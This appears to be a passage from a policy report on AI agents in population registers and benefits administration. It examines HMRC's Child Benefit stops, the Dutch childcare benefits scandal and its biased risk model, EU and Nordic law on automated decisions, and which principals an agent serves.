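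An agent with the power to open enquiries could have sent letters in an afternoon about all 40,537 matches that HMRC received for the rollout. Before sending any, it should look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first. Employment records were a good choice because they come from employers, while the travel data came from airlines. But when HMRC finally ran the check, it cleared only 5,327 of the 14,156 eligible families (38 percent), and it can't clear people who are self-employed or have no job. An agent that finds nothing in the second source therefore mustn't treat the gap as confirmation that the family has left.

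When an agent copies an entry that has a "disputed" mark, like the Dutch one for entries under investigation, it should copy the mark too. The mark should include the disputed fact, a date and a contact for questions. A language model writing a short summary of a file could easily leave the mark out, so ordinary software should carry it from one system to the next.

A questioned entry should be marked only after someone has found the objection plausible. The Swedish agency, for example, acts on only a small share of the error notices it receives. If it marked every reported entry, and banks refused everyone with a mark, the marks could do more harm than the errors. An AI agent that finds a mark should check the fact instead of turning the person away.

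Most important, an agent should warn people before it stops a payment. Advance notice would have given nearly all of the 14,400 families a chance to answer while the money was still coming in, including those whom the employment check couldn't clear. It would also have been cheap. A family with two children gets £44.95 a week, or about £195 a month. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants at that rate for one more month would have cost HMRC £1.8 million, or 3 percent of the £60 million it saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover some of that money afterwards.

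The balance is different if the payment is large and impossible to recover, or if a warning would let a fraudster empty an account. The agent could then hold a single transaction while someone checks it, without interrupting regular income.

A warning also has to reach the person. During the relaunch, HMRC followed up its letters with calls and texts. If nobody replies to a warning, an agent should likewise try another channel before it stops a payment.

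## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state demanded whole years of childcare benefit back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made a small mistake or none at all. Some took a decade to get out of the resulting debt, whereas most of the families whose Child Benefit HMRC wrongly stopped were receiving it again within months. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

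The algorithm that people often blame for the scandal was one part of a longer chain of events, which started with mostly correct entries in the population register. No AI agent took part, and the only self-learning system was a statistical model that chose which applications human staff would check.

About 583,000 households received childcare benefit in 2020, according to *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, then part of the Tax Administration, pays parents an advance before checking their claim and recovers any overpayment later. Parents get their money quickly, but an error can grow for a year or more before anyone finds it.

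The system was also easy to cheat. In what the Dutch call the "Bulgarian fraud", a gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The case added to the political pressure already on the office to find fraud.

### Second nationalities that nobody deleted

Until January 2014, the Dutch population register recorded any other nationality a Dutch citizen held, so a woman born in Rotterdam to Turkish parents could be listed as both Dutch and Turkish. The register that replaced it lists her only as Dutch.

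Changes to the register went every night to a database that the whole Tax Administration shared, and only from there to the benefits office's own system. In 2010 the office had filled that system with data on everyone living in the country, whether or not they claimed benefits.

The benefits office kept its own copy of people's second nationalities for years after the rules changed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the authority fined the finance minister, gives the dates. The register stopped passing on second nationalities in January 2015, and the Tax Administration deleted them from the shared database that July. In May 2018, the benefits office still held two nationalities for 1.4 million people, though it can't say how many were Dutch parents claiming childcare benefit. Ordinary caseworkers could look up this information until July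 2019, and the office deleted the last of it on 30 June 2020.

The office needs to know some nationalities, because a claimant must be Dutch or live in the country legally. A Dutch claimant meets this requirement regardless of any second nationality, so the authority found that the office had stored Dutch claimants' second nationalities unlawfully. When the authority first asked about this in 2017, the Tax Administration replied that it held no such data. The office's director admitted in 2019 that this was incorrect.

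### How the risk model worked

From April 2013 to November 2019, the model gave new applications and changes to existing ones a risk score between 0 and 1 before each monthly payment. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It scored each new case by comparing it with these examples on dozens of indicators, such as the number of childcare hours and the distance between the family's home and the childminder.

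One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. A foreign nationality raised the score, but not by enough to produce a high score on its own. The model didn't distinguish between foreign nationalities. It treated anyone with both Dutch and another nationality as Dutch, so the second nationalities that the office had kept didn't affect the score.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could document the use of this nationality indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, but the Tax Administration says it began in 2013. The indicator dropped out of the model when retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The authority found it discriminatory because it didn't match the legal test for the benefit. For example, a Polish mother registered in Utrecht has the same right to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour, but the model gave her a higher risk score. An indicator that combined nationality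 with registration and residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive.

The model was still biased after nationality was dropped. A 2022 government analysis found that another indicator, "age-BSN", also had a discriminatory effect. The BSN is the Dutch citizen service number, and people who immigrate as adults presumably get theirs later in life than people born in the Netherlands. The people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

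The highest-scoring cases went to human caseworkers. Parents with new applications had to wait for the money, while parents changing an existing benefit kept receiving the old amount until the caseworker had finished. The caseworker usually asked for documents and then approved, lowered or stopped the benefit.

Uijlenbroek (2019), then head of the Tax Administration, confirmed to the data protection authority in *Uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* that caseworkers didn't learn why the model had picked a case. They knew only that the case was supposed to be risky. They couldn't tell whether the reason was an implausible number of childcare hours or partly the mother's Polish passport, so they couldn't notice that the selection was unfair.

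### What the high hit rate meant

According to the authority's report, 100 cases a month were sent for manual review. Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study that the benefits office sent to parliament, reports that the model selected 26,054 applications for childcare benefit, or about 326 a month over 80 months, and 66,828 for rent benefit. This later, much higher count is probably more accurate because it comes from the case data.

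In 60 to 70 percent of the selected cases, caseworkers lowered or stopped the benefit. The study's sample of files suggests that incomplete answers to requests for documents may explain this rate better than the model's ability to find errors. In 100 childcare cases where the office stopped the benefit after the model had selected them, it had sent a letter asking for documents in 92 and got no complete answer in 88 of those. It sent a reminder in only 6 of the 88, although the law required a reminder and a further wait before it could stop the money. In some procedures, the office sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time.

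Many of the model's hits were therefore people who hadn't fully answered a letter, and some of them may have been entitled to the benefit. If the office used such cases as training examples of incorrect applications, the model would have become better at finding people who don't answer letters. The 93,000 selections led to only about 3,700 objections, or one for every 25 cases, but in the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 objections and requests for review succeeded.

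The office's management shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it didn't comply with EU data protection law. In November 2021, the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for storing the second nationalities and for using nationality in the model and in fraud searches. The minister accepted the findings. The authority found discrimination by nationality but didn't consider racial discrimination proven.

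### Suspicion of whole groups

People designed and ordered the fraud searches, which were separate from the model. In 2013, an employee asked for a monthly overview of benefit applications by nationality, to see whether any group had become more active. When the office received a tip-off about a childcare provider, staff also looked up the nationalities of the parents who used it. They believed a homogeneous group could be a sign of organised fraud. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found no evidence that this had helped any investigation.

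Two cases from 2014 went further. In one, tax inspectors found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, all filed from a single internet address linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. They suspected somebody was exploiting these people. The benefits office responded by retrieving the data of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The authority never found out why a tip-off about at most 150 people led to a search of thousands. The office's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse.

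In the other case, two identity numbers from an earlier fraud investigation had become active again. The office retrieved the data of all 363 Bulgarians who had applied for childcare benefit in the preceding seven months, judged 246 of them risky and decided to send them a special letter. Such a search could include a Dutch citizen who also held one of these nationalities, so the old second nationalities could matter here.

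The office also treated parents as suspects because of the childminding agency they used, without needing a risk score. In 2014, it stopped the benefits of parents who were clients of an agency in Eindhoven that it suspected of fraud. The National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and concluded in 2017 that it had been disproportionately harsh.

### A small fault and a full repayment

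These checks ruined parents largely because of a rule about repayment. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the office treated them as having no right to any benefit for that year.

Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000 and the mother should pay €1,000. She can prove that she paid €800 of her share. Under the strict rule, she must repay the whole €10,000. If the benefit were reduced in proportion to the costs she could prove, she would owe about €182.

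The office could label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". At times it did so automatically when the debt exceeded a certain amount, without requiring evidence of what the parent had intended. Parents with this label could be refused a personal repayment plan. A shortfall of €200 could therefore leave a parent with a debt of €10,000, which could be treated as proof of bad faith and have to be repaid at once. Of the childcare applications that the model had selected, 3,085 (12 percent) led to this label, compared with about 1 percent of the rent applications.

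Going to court seldom helped parents. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted for years that the law required full repayment, and lower courts mostly followed it. In October 2019, the Council changed its position and allowed a proportionate calculation. In a 2021 review of its own work, it acknowledged that it had kept to the strict interpretation for too long. The wording of the law had always allowed a milder reading, so the tax office and the judges share the blame with parliament.

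Parents also had trouble finding out what they were supposed to have done wrong. In some cases, the office didn't give the courts all the documents it held. The authority found that an employee had deleted the nationality searches, citing privacy law, and that the office had lost the documents on the tip-off behind the Ghanaian search. Nobody had documented how the model was trained before March 2016. The benefits office now says it can't reconstruct why the model selected a particular person.

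### The algorithm or the law

The model made foreigners more likely to face a check, which could cost a family a year's benefit. The parliamentary inquiry of 2024, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), found that the model had no statistically relevant risk indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation. The model was meant to find applications that were likely to contain errors, but the inquiry found that officials also treated a high score as a sign of fraud.

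The case that law and administration caused the scandal is stronger. Compensation covers benefit years as far back as 2005, eight years before the model existed. After the model selected a case, staff made every decision to lower or stop a benefit, and they applied the same strict rules to cases that reached them in other ways. The inquiry blamed parliament, the government and the courts.

The benefits office's study compared 1,200 cases that the model had selected with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, so the comparison works only for childcare benefit, where the other cases came from a check on people with high benefit amounts. The researchers had picked 100 cases in each group because the parent was a recognised victim of the scandal. Excluding those, 146 of 500 people selected by the model were recognised victims, compared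 with 145 of 500 in the other group. Once people came under scrutiny, they were apparently about equally likely to be recognised victims whether or not the model had selected them.

The 29 percent doesn't apply to everyone the model selected, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases for each outcome, such as a stopped or a raised benefit. Both groups had been checked, so the comparison can't show how much better off people would have been without a check. The benefits office was studying itself, and its own caseworkers read the files, although two outside professors validated the design and results.

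Nobody has established how many victims the model harmed. The closest figure is that, by January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people it had selected were also recognised victims. That is about one in eight of the parents recognised by the end of 2025, though the overlap may have grown since it was counted. The overlap doesn't prove that the model caused the harm, because some of the 5,500 were selected only for rent benefit, and others may have been wronged in a different year or after a different check. The figure could also leave out people the model harmed, because the office passed risk scores to teams investigating organised fraud, but the accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that this hadn't directly led to stopped benefits.

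The repayment rule mattered more than the model's bias, as a rough calculation with invented probabilities illustrates. Suppose the bias doubles a foreign mother's chance of a check from 1 to 2 percent, and a check has a 60 percent chance of finding the €200 shortfall from the earlier example. Under the strict rule, her expected loss is 0.02 × 0.6 × €10,000 = €120. Removing the bias would halve this to €60, while keeping the bias but making repayment proportionate would cut it to about €2. Discrimination would be wrong even if she lost only €2, but an unbiased model would still have sent families to an office that could ruin them over a minor fault.

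### Repairing the damage

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). The government had assessed 69,218 of them and recognised 43,753 as victims, or 63 percent of those assessed.

The compensation includes 25 percent of the amount the parent wrongly lost, for material damage, and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted, for distress. A parent who wrongly lost €20,000 and had problems for ten years gets €5,000 for material damage and €10,000 for distress. Every recognised parent receives at least €30,000 in total. About 60 percent got that minimum, 1,864 parents got more than €90,000, and the average was €40,418.

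The assessment of victims also produced errors. The government started with a quick test, then did a full assessment that used more information and let parents tell their own story. By March 2026, 14,805 parents had failed the quick test but been recognised as victims in the full assessment, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the ministry's answers to questions from parliament. They make up about a third of all recognised victims.

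According to the same answers, the total cost was €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, out of a budget of €11.3 billion. Only about €1.7 billion of this was basic compensation for parents. The repair programme also pays for debt relief, further damages, schemes for children and former partners, support from municipalities and a staff that exceeded 2,300 at the start of 2025.

Much of the remaining work concerns parents whose losses exceeded the basic compensation, such as those who lost a business or a home. About 19,000 had applied for additional damages by March 2026, and 3,300 of these cases were finished. The committee that calculates actual losses can handle about 900 people a year but had a queue of some 9,000, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament. The ministry is therefore steering people towards standard sums,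 which are quicker and, it expects, higher for many parents than an individual calculation.

There were also 8,703 open objections at the end of 2025. By then, courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide by a set date, and it had missed the deadline in 14,083 of those cases (79 percent). The government still aims to finish the financial compensation by the end of 2027, but concedes that slow objections or a rush of individual claims could delay it.

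### What carries over to agents

The entries that did harm were mostly true. Better matching or safer write access wouldn't have helped a Ghanaian parent whom the office investigated because the register correctly listed her as Ghanaian. An agent should therefore get only the fields its task requires. To check whether a Dutch mother may claim the benefit, it needs to know that she is Dutch but not that she is also Turkish. When a register stops recording something, each organization that holds copies of the data should have to delete them or give a legal reason for keeping them. Otherwise, an agent with access to an old database could find and use the data without anyone having planned it.

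Discrimination could be harder to detect in an agent. The Dutch model assigned points to a list of indicators, so the authority could see that nationality counted. An agent that reads a whole file could infer a person's origins from a name, a birthplace or a translated certificate, even without a nationality field. Its written explanation might not mention that inference. Investigators would need a log of the data it retrieved and a way to rerun the case with the name or birthplace changed.

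The lost records also show why an authority should decide in advance how long to keep an agent's instructions, searches and results. Privacy law limits how long an office may keep personal data, but those limits do not justify destroying evidence that people need to challenge a decision.

Human involvement alone is not a safeguard either. People ordered the group searches, read the files and stopped the payments. An agent that gave its reasons would be an improvement on the risk model, but caseworkers would also need the time and authority to disagree with it. The case is weaker evidence on whether human review can work under better conditions, because these caseworkers had to apply a harsh rule.

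The legal steps required before stopping a payment are easier to enforce. Ordinary software could prevent an agent from stopping a benefit until the agent has sent a reminder and the deadline has passed. This would have blocked many of the stops in the study's sample, regardless of who or what had selected the case.

An agent would also remove a limit that protected most Dutch families. The office could check only a few hundred of the model's childcare cases a month, so checking all 583,000 households would have taken about 150 years. An agent could perhaps check them all in a few days. Checking everyone would have ended the unfairness of singling out foreigners, but under the strict rule it would also have left far more families with ruinous debts.

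It would not be enough for an agent to follow the law more closely than the Dutch officials did. The officials broke the law in some respects, but the country's highest administrative court supported the most damaging rule, and an agent that applied that rule flawlessly would have reclaimed the €10,000. The agent shouldn't invent a milder rule, since nobody could then predict or appeal its decisions consistently. But it could calculate that the mother's debt was 50 times her shortfall, hold the demand and send the case to someone with the power to make an exception. It could also report how often this happened. Thousands of such reports would have made it much harder for ministers and judges to treat each family as an isolated case.

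## Which decisions Nordic law lets a machine make

In the Nordic countries, software decides many cases without human review, whereas in the Dutch scandal caseworkers made every decision to lower or stop a benefit after the risk model had selected a case. Two EU laws limit such automated decisions, and within those limits Sweden, Finland, Norway and Denmark have different rules on which cases qualify and what kind of software may decide them.

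### The EU rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers decisions made by an AI agent as well as those made by a fixed rule, such as one that stops a pension whenever the register lists someone as dead.

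A register office can seldom use the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent, since people don't enter into contracts with the population register. It needs the third exception, which lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions if that law also contains suitable safeguards. National parliaments therefore decide much of what a register office may automate.

Whether writing an entry counts as a "decision" depends partly on the entry. When the Swedish Tax Agency registers joint custody, the entry changes who has custody, so it clearly has legal effects. A death entry only records something that has happened, and a lawyer could argue that the decision comes later, when the pension office stops the pension. That argument is weak if the pension office's software acts on the entry automatically, because nobody reconsiders the matter before the pensioner loses her income.

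"Solely" is also hard to define. A clerk who approves 400 proposed entries in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency Schufa that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's proposed register entries if clerks accept nearly all of them.

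### Which register uses the AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which must have logs, risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including public benefits, law enforcement and migration. The list doesn't include keeping a population or civil register, and according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it is exhaustive.

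Some uses of register data are on the list, however:

| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Records a death or a new address | Not listed |
| Decides whether someone gets a pension | Yes |
| Flags benefit claims for investigation by staff | Yes |
| Tells a benefits caseworker how old a claimant is | Listed, but normally exempt |
| Helps the authorities examine an application for a residence permit | Listed |

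An agent that wrongly recorded Maria Holm as dead would therefore probably not be high-risk, whereas an AI system that decided whether to stop her pension would be. The draft partly addresses this by treating linked AI systems, including agents, as one system if together they materially influence a decision in a listed use. An agent built both to record deaths and to stop pensions would be high-risk as a whole. But if the agent only updates the register and a fixed rule at the pension office then stops the pension, there may be no high-risk system, because the AI Act doesn't treat software as AI if people wrote all the rules it follows.

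A system stays on the high-risk list even when a human is involved, because its classification depends on its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of software that flags possibly fraudulent benefit claims. The software is high-risk even though a caseworker takes over, because a flag can lead to delay or suspension. The Dutch risk model would fit this description.

A system can be exempt if it performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as sorting documents or detecting duplicates. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document the assessment and register the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people, for instance by evaluating their reliability or economic situation, cannot be exempt. These examples come from a draft that the European Commission published for consultation on 19 May 2026, so they could still change.

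*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An office that started using a benefits agent in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the duties applied. Replacing the agent's language model might shorten that period, although it is unclear when a new model would count as a significant change.

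The same regulation lets authorities process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias in AI systems, including those outside the high-risk category. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data isn't enough, and they must delete the data afterwards. This provision would let a register office check whether its agent rejects more address changes from some ethnic groups than from others, but it doesn't require the office to do so.

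### Sweden's broad permission

Under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, one official may take a decision alone, several may take it together, or the authority may automate it. The section does not limit automation to particular types of case or techniques, so an authority could use a fixed rule, a statistical model or, in principle, an AI agent.

An authority that automates a decision must still investigate the case properly and normally has to give reasons if the decision affects someone more than slightly. An authority that relies on a model whose results nobody can explain could breach these duties, even though section 28 permits automation. It is also debatable whether such a short provision contains the safeguards that Article 22 requires.

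Sweden's new population register data act, Svensk författningssamling's *Folkbokföringsdatalag* (2026), took effect on 2 April 2026 but contains no rule on automated decisions. It governs how the Tax Agency handles personal data in its registration work, including who may see the data and how long the agency may keep them. The agency may also analyse the data and select cases to prevent and find errors. It must document how it weighed the expected result against the intrusion into people's privacy, and the methods and search terms it used, so that someone can check them afterwards. A supplementary ordinance, Svensk författningssamling's *Folkbokföringsdataförordning* (2026), requires the agency to have routines for designing its selection models.

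These duties address one of the Dutch failures, since nobody had documented how the risk model was trained in its first years. The act also forbids searches meant to pick out people by sensitive data, which the EU defines to include ethnic origin but not citizenship. The ban therefore might not stop a search for all Ghanaian citizens, like the one the Dutch benefits office ran, although discrimination law could.

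### Finland's written rules

Finland has gone the other way. In 2019, a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the Finnish Tax Administration's automated decisions lacked an adequate legal basis. Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act, which entered into force on 1 May 2023. According to Finlex's *434/2003* (2003), the text of the act in the state's legal database, an authority may let software conclude a case on these conditions:

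- The case requires no case-by-case discretion, or an official has already assessed the parts that do.
- The software follows the law and written processing rules that the authority drew up in advance.
- The person can demand a correction free of charge, and software may never decide that demand. The authority doesn't have to offer this route if it has granted what the person asked for and nobody else is affected.
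- The authority tells the person that software decided the case and where to find the document that authorised this, known as a deployment decision.

The last condition also covers cases that end without a formal decision, as may happen when a register office simply changes an entry. The authority must then tell the person what information the software relied on.

Learned models don't fit easily into this system. Hirvonen (2023), a Finnish legal researcher, described the bill before its adoption as limited to "rule-based" automation. The transport agency, Traficom, says it doesn't use learning AI in its automated decisions. Officials could perhaps train a very small model, read every branch and adopt the result as a written rule, but they couldn't do that with a language model, whose billions of numerical settings don't correspond to legal conditions.

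The law doesn't require an automated decision to name a responsible official, or even the contact person that decisions must usually name. A recipient can find the rules that produced the decision, but may not learn from the letter whom to ask about them.

Finland's population register authority, Digi- ja väestötietovirasto, commented on an early version of these plans in 2020. It thought wrong decisions were more likely when the facts were ambiguous or the case involved discretion, and it considered that a law that excluded such cases from automation could satisfy Article 22. But it wanted lawmakers to consider making more use of learning AI later.

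The Finnish chapter doesn't apply if an official reviews and approves the outcome. PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, explains that using software to prepare a draft for an official doesn't count as automated decision-making in the Finnish sense. A learned model or an agent could therefore write the draft. If the official approves it without really reading it, the outcome is much the same as an automated decision, but without the chapter's safeguards. The Schufa ruling may limit this workaround.

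### Norway and Denmark

Norway permits automation through the laws of particular agencies. Its welfare administration act lets the agency fully automate decisions, but if a legal condition calls for discretion, the outcome must be beyond doubt. The person concerned has a right to a manual review. The Norwegian rule is slightly more flexible than the Finnish one because software may decide an obvious case even if the legal condition is vague. However, someone first has to define "beyond doubt" in a form that software can apply, and a high confidence score from a model doesn't mean the outcome is beyond doubt.

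Denmark's Public Administration Act dates from the 1980s and has traditionally had no general rule on automated decisions. Authorities rely on the laws governing each field and on ordinary principles of administrative law. The Danish ombudsman expects them to build these principles into a computer system from the start, for example by making sure that the person concerned can comment before a decision when the law requires this.

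Legal researchers from the Nordic and Baltic countries found that courts play little part in overseeing digital administration and that the Nordic ombudsmen have taken the lead (Nordic Council of Ministers, 2024). An ombudsman can examine a whole system after a single complaint, whereas a court usually decides one person's case. But ombudsmen mostly issue criticism and recommendations, which authorities can be slow to follow.

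### Checking software before it decides

Finland's insistence on written rules makes sense because lawyers can check such rules before anyone uses them. Take an invented rule for address changes:

1. A lawyer turns the law into conditions. The person has logged in with a secure electronic identification, is an adult reporting only their own move, and has no protected address. The flat is on the official list, and nobody else is registered there.
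2. A programmer writes each condition as a separate test with the answer yes or no, and notes which provision it comes from.
3. The lawyer goes through every combination of answers. Five tests give 32 combinations. The software registers the move if all five answers are yes, and sends the other 31 combinations to a clerk.
4. After the launch, the same answers always give the same result. If someone finds a mistake in the rule, the office can run the corrected version on old cases and find everyone affected.

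PRH similarly automated changes of contact details in the Finnish business register (PRH, 2024). The person must use the electronic service and prove their identity securely. An annex to PRH's deployment decision contains the processing rules, including those for selecting which notices the software may handle. PRH also checked that the cases involved no discretion that would prevent automation. This register covers businesses, but its fixed rule works much like one for residents' addresses.

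Developers give a learned model thousands of past cases, and a training program adjusts the model's settings until its answers match most of the past decisions. No single setting represents a condition such as "the flat is on the official list", so a lawyer can test the model's answers but can't go through the conditions that produce them.

Testing gives weaker assurance. Suppose a lawyer tries the model on 3,000 randomly chosen address changes and finds no errors. The lawyer can then be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 0.1 percent. In half a million address changes a year, that still allows up to 500 errors, and nobody knows in advance whom they will affect. The result also holds only for cases like those in the test. If developers retrain the model, or people start reporting their moves differently, someone has to test it again. An agent built on a language model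 may also give different answers to two reports of the same facts because they are worded differently.

A fixed rule can be readable and still unsafe. Thirty interacting yes/no tests produce more than a billion combinations, and nobody will check them all. Checking the rule also doesn't show whether the answers it receives are true. If an agent misreads a scanned lease and wrongly answers "yes" to one of the five tests, a correctly applied rule will still register the wrong address. The Finnish business register avoids this problem by accepting automated changes only from structured electronic notices.

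A learned model can also be more accurate than a simple rule. For example, it might detect that an applicant has copied the flat number from the door instead of the official list. That is a good reason to use the model to warn the applicant or send the case to a clerk, but a weaker reason to let it decide, because a rejected applicant needs to know which legal condition they failed to meet.

### A routine move and a disputed home

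A woman who moves alone into an empty flat and reports it online meets all five conditions in the invented rule. Her address can determine where she pays municipal tax, so the decision affects her legally and Article 22 probably applies. Swedish law permits automation here, and Finland's conditions are easy to meet because the rule needs no discretion. The decision grants her request and takes nothing from anyone else. There is little reason to use an agent for this, since a fixed rule is cheaper and easier to check.

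Even simple cases can have exceptions. Finland's PRH automated a penalty for firms that hadn't reported an address, but left out sole traders. PRH (2025) explains that a sole trader with a protected address in the population register doesn't have to report contact details to the business register. An official has to check this. Someone who knows the field should therefore review the rule before launch, because a programmer might never have heard of protected addresses.

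Suppose a man spends four nights a week in Malmö and three in Copenhagen. His former wife tells the Swedish Tax Agency that he lives in Denmark. He says he stays in Copenhagen only because his mother is ill. Someone has to decide which account to believe, how long the arrangement is likely to last and whether he still regularly sleeps in Malmö.

No written rule can settle this in advance without ignoring something important. A rule that counted only nights would keep him in the register, but officials would have to take his word, or his former wife's, for the count. Using a learned model, they might find that 85 percent of people with similar jobs, rents and travel turned out to live abroad. That would help them decide whether to investigate, but he may be among the other 15 percent, and the figure doesn't take account of his point about his mother.

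Under the Finnish approach, an official would have to assess where the man lives before software could update the entry and send the letter. Swedish law doesn't explicitly rule out an automated decision, but the agency would still have to investigate and give reasons that address his evidence, which in practice requires a caseworker. An agent could help by collecting the documents, setting out both accounts and listing what is missing. Neither case appears to be high-risk under the AI Act, although he could lose access to benefits if he is removed from the register.

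### Registering foreign workers in Sweden

The Swedish Tax Agency has tried to use machine learning to automate more decisions about people who work in Sweden temporarily and have to register for tax. Registering for tax isn't the same as entering the population register. *Automated artificial intelligence and machine learning supported tax registration for non-Swedish customers*, on the website of the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), describes the project.

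Swedish residents could already register for tax quickly online, but foreign workers had to use paper, and delays could last several weeks when many applied at once. The tax agency began work on a digital service in 2019 and opened it in the summer of 2020. In 2021, new legislation extended Swedish tax to more temporary workers.

Two parts of the system used machine learning. A statistical model would assess the risk in each application, and other software would interpret foreign identity papers and government documents, which come in many formats. Staff continued to handle cases manually, partly so that the risk model could learn from those cases. The agency planned to use the risk assessment to determine which applicants it could register automatically, almost in real time. The project description mentions no AI agent.

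The agency expected the AI to reach good levels of accuracy in early 2022. EIPA's description presents the process as faster, less prone to error and more resistant to fraud, but gives no error rate, number of applications or share of cases that the system decided alone. It shows what the tax agency wanted to automate but gives little evidence of whether the automation worked.

The design also has a weakness that would not show up in everyday statistics. Suppose 10,000 people apply and the agency should refuse 200 of them. The model sends 2,000 applications to staff, who find 150 of the 200. The software approves the other 8,000, including the remaining 50. Nobody checks those 8,000, so the agency doesn't discover the 50 mistakes. If it retrains the model on the cases that staff handled, the model won't learn from those mistakes.

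The agency can address this by having staff check a random sample of the automatic approvals too. If they checked 800, they would find about five mistakes on average, which would suggest about 50 in total. The checks make some low-risk applicants wait, but without them the agency can't know whether its idea of low risk is right.

### Two Swedish failures

In 2018, the Swedish Public Employment Service had to withdraw an automated system that checked whether jobseekers had met the conditions for their benefits. The system, which did not involve an AI agent, probably got between 10 and 15 percent of its decisions wrong. At that rate, a test on 200 ordinary cases would have shown 20 to 30 mistakes on average, so comparing the system's decisions with manual ones before the launch, or checking a small random sample soon after it, should have revealed the problem.

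Gothenburg made a more basic mistake in 2020, when it used software to assign children to schools. The software measured distances in a straight line instead of along routes that children could take. A wide river runs through the city, so a school that looked close on the map could be a long journey away. Hundreds of children got places at unsuitable schools. The straight-line measure was a fixed rule that a lawyer could have checked in advance, but evidently nobody checked it properly.

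One mother took the city to court and lost because she couldn't prove how the software had worked. A published deployment decision like Finland's wouldn't have corrected the placements, but it would have let her read the rule, see that it ignored the river, and show that to the court.

Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions at three national agencies in 2020. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient but their checks and follow-up were inadequate. This suggests that a broad legal permission to automate decisions can work well for routine cases while leaving too much of the checking to each agency's discretion.

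### Good data and trust

A common argument against copying the Nordic countries is that their automation depends on conditions other states lack. Their registers are fairly accurate; in Sweden, two to three percent of people are registered wrongly. Most residents have secure electronic identification, and many willingly tell the authorities when they move. If people fear the state or gain nothing by reporting, the entries will be worse, however good the software is.

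Data quality can matter more than the rule itself. Suppose two countries each have 100,000 pensioners, of whom 4,000 die in a year, and both use the same fixed rule to stop pensions when someone dies. A lawyer who checked only the rule would approve it in both countries. Both registers record every real death, but one also wrongly lists 1 in 10,000 living pensioners as dead, so the rule wrongly stops about 10 pensions, or 0.25 percent of all those it stops. The other wrongly lists 2 percent of living pensioners as dead, so the rule wrongly stops 1,920 pensions, or about a third of all those it stops.

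The claim that digital services depend on existing trust in the state is less convincing. The Nordic Council of Ministers counts the public sectors of the Baltic and Nordic states among the most digitalised in the world. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania built their systems after leaving the Soviet Union in 1991, when they had little tradition of trust in the state to rely on. Reliable digital services may have created some of the trust people now have.

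Trust can also hide errors, because people who expect the authority to be right may not read an automated letter carefully. The low number of complaints will then make the system look better than it is. A Nordic register's average quality is also a poor guide to how well automation works for newcomers, whose names and documents are often harder to match.

Before another state automates the stopping of pensions, it could test whether its data are good enough by picking 100 recent death entries at random and trying to reach the people concerned. It would probably find nobody alive in the better of the two invented registers, and about 32 people alive in the worse one.

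## Whose instructions an agent should follow

Finnish authorities write down the rules for their decision software before it handles any cases. An agent built on a language model gets new instructions whenever someone types a message, and instructions can come from a minister, a caseworker, a citizen or the text of a forged lease. An agent's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose instructions it follows.

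### The authority's agent and the citizen's agent

An agent that works for a register authority has that authority as its principal, even when it is talking to the public. When a mother asks Diia.AI for her daughter's extract, the ministry has already decided which services the agent offers and which records it can open. The mother can choose among those services, but she can't tell the agent to look up her neighbour. Estonia's state-run assistant, Bürokratt, has a narrower job. According to RIA's *Artificial Intelligence*, it helps people find information about public services and passes them to a human when it can't answer their questions.

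Inside the authority, a caseworker might assign the agent a case, but only the official responsible for the system could change its standing instructions. The agent may need to read entries about millions of people over a year, but in each case it should see only the fields that the case requires.

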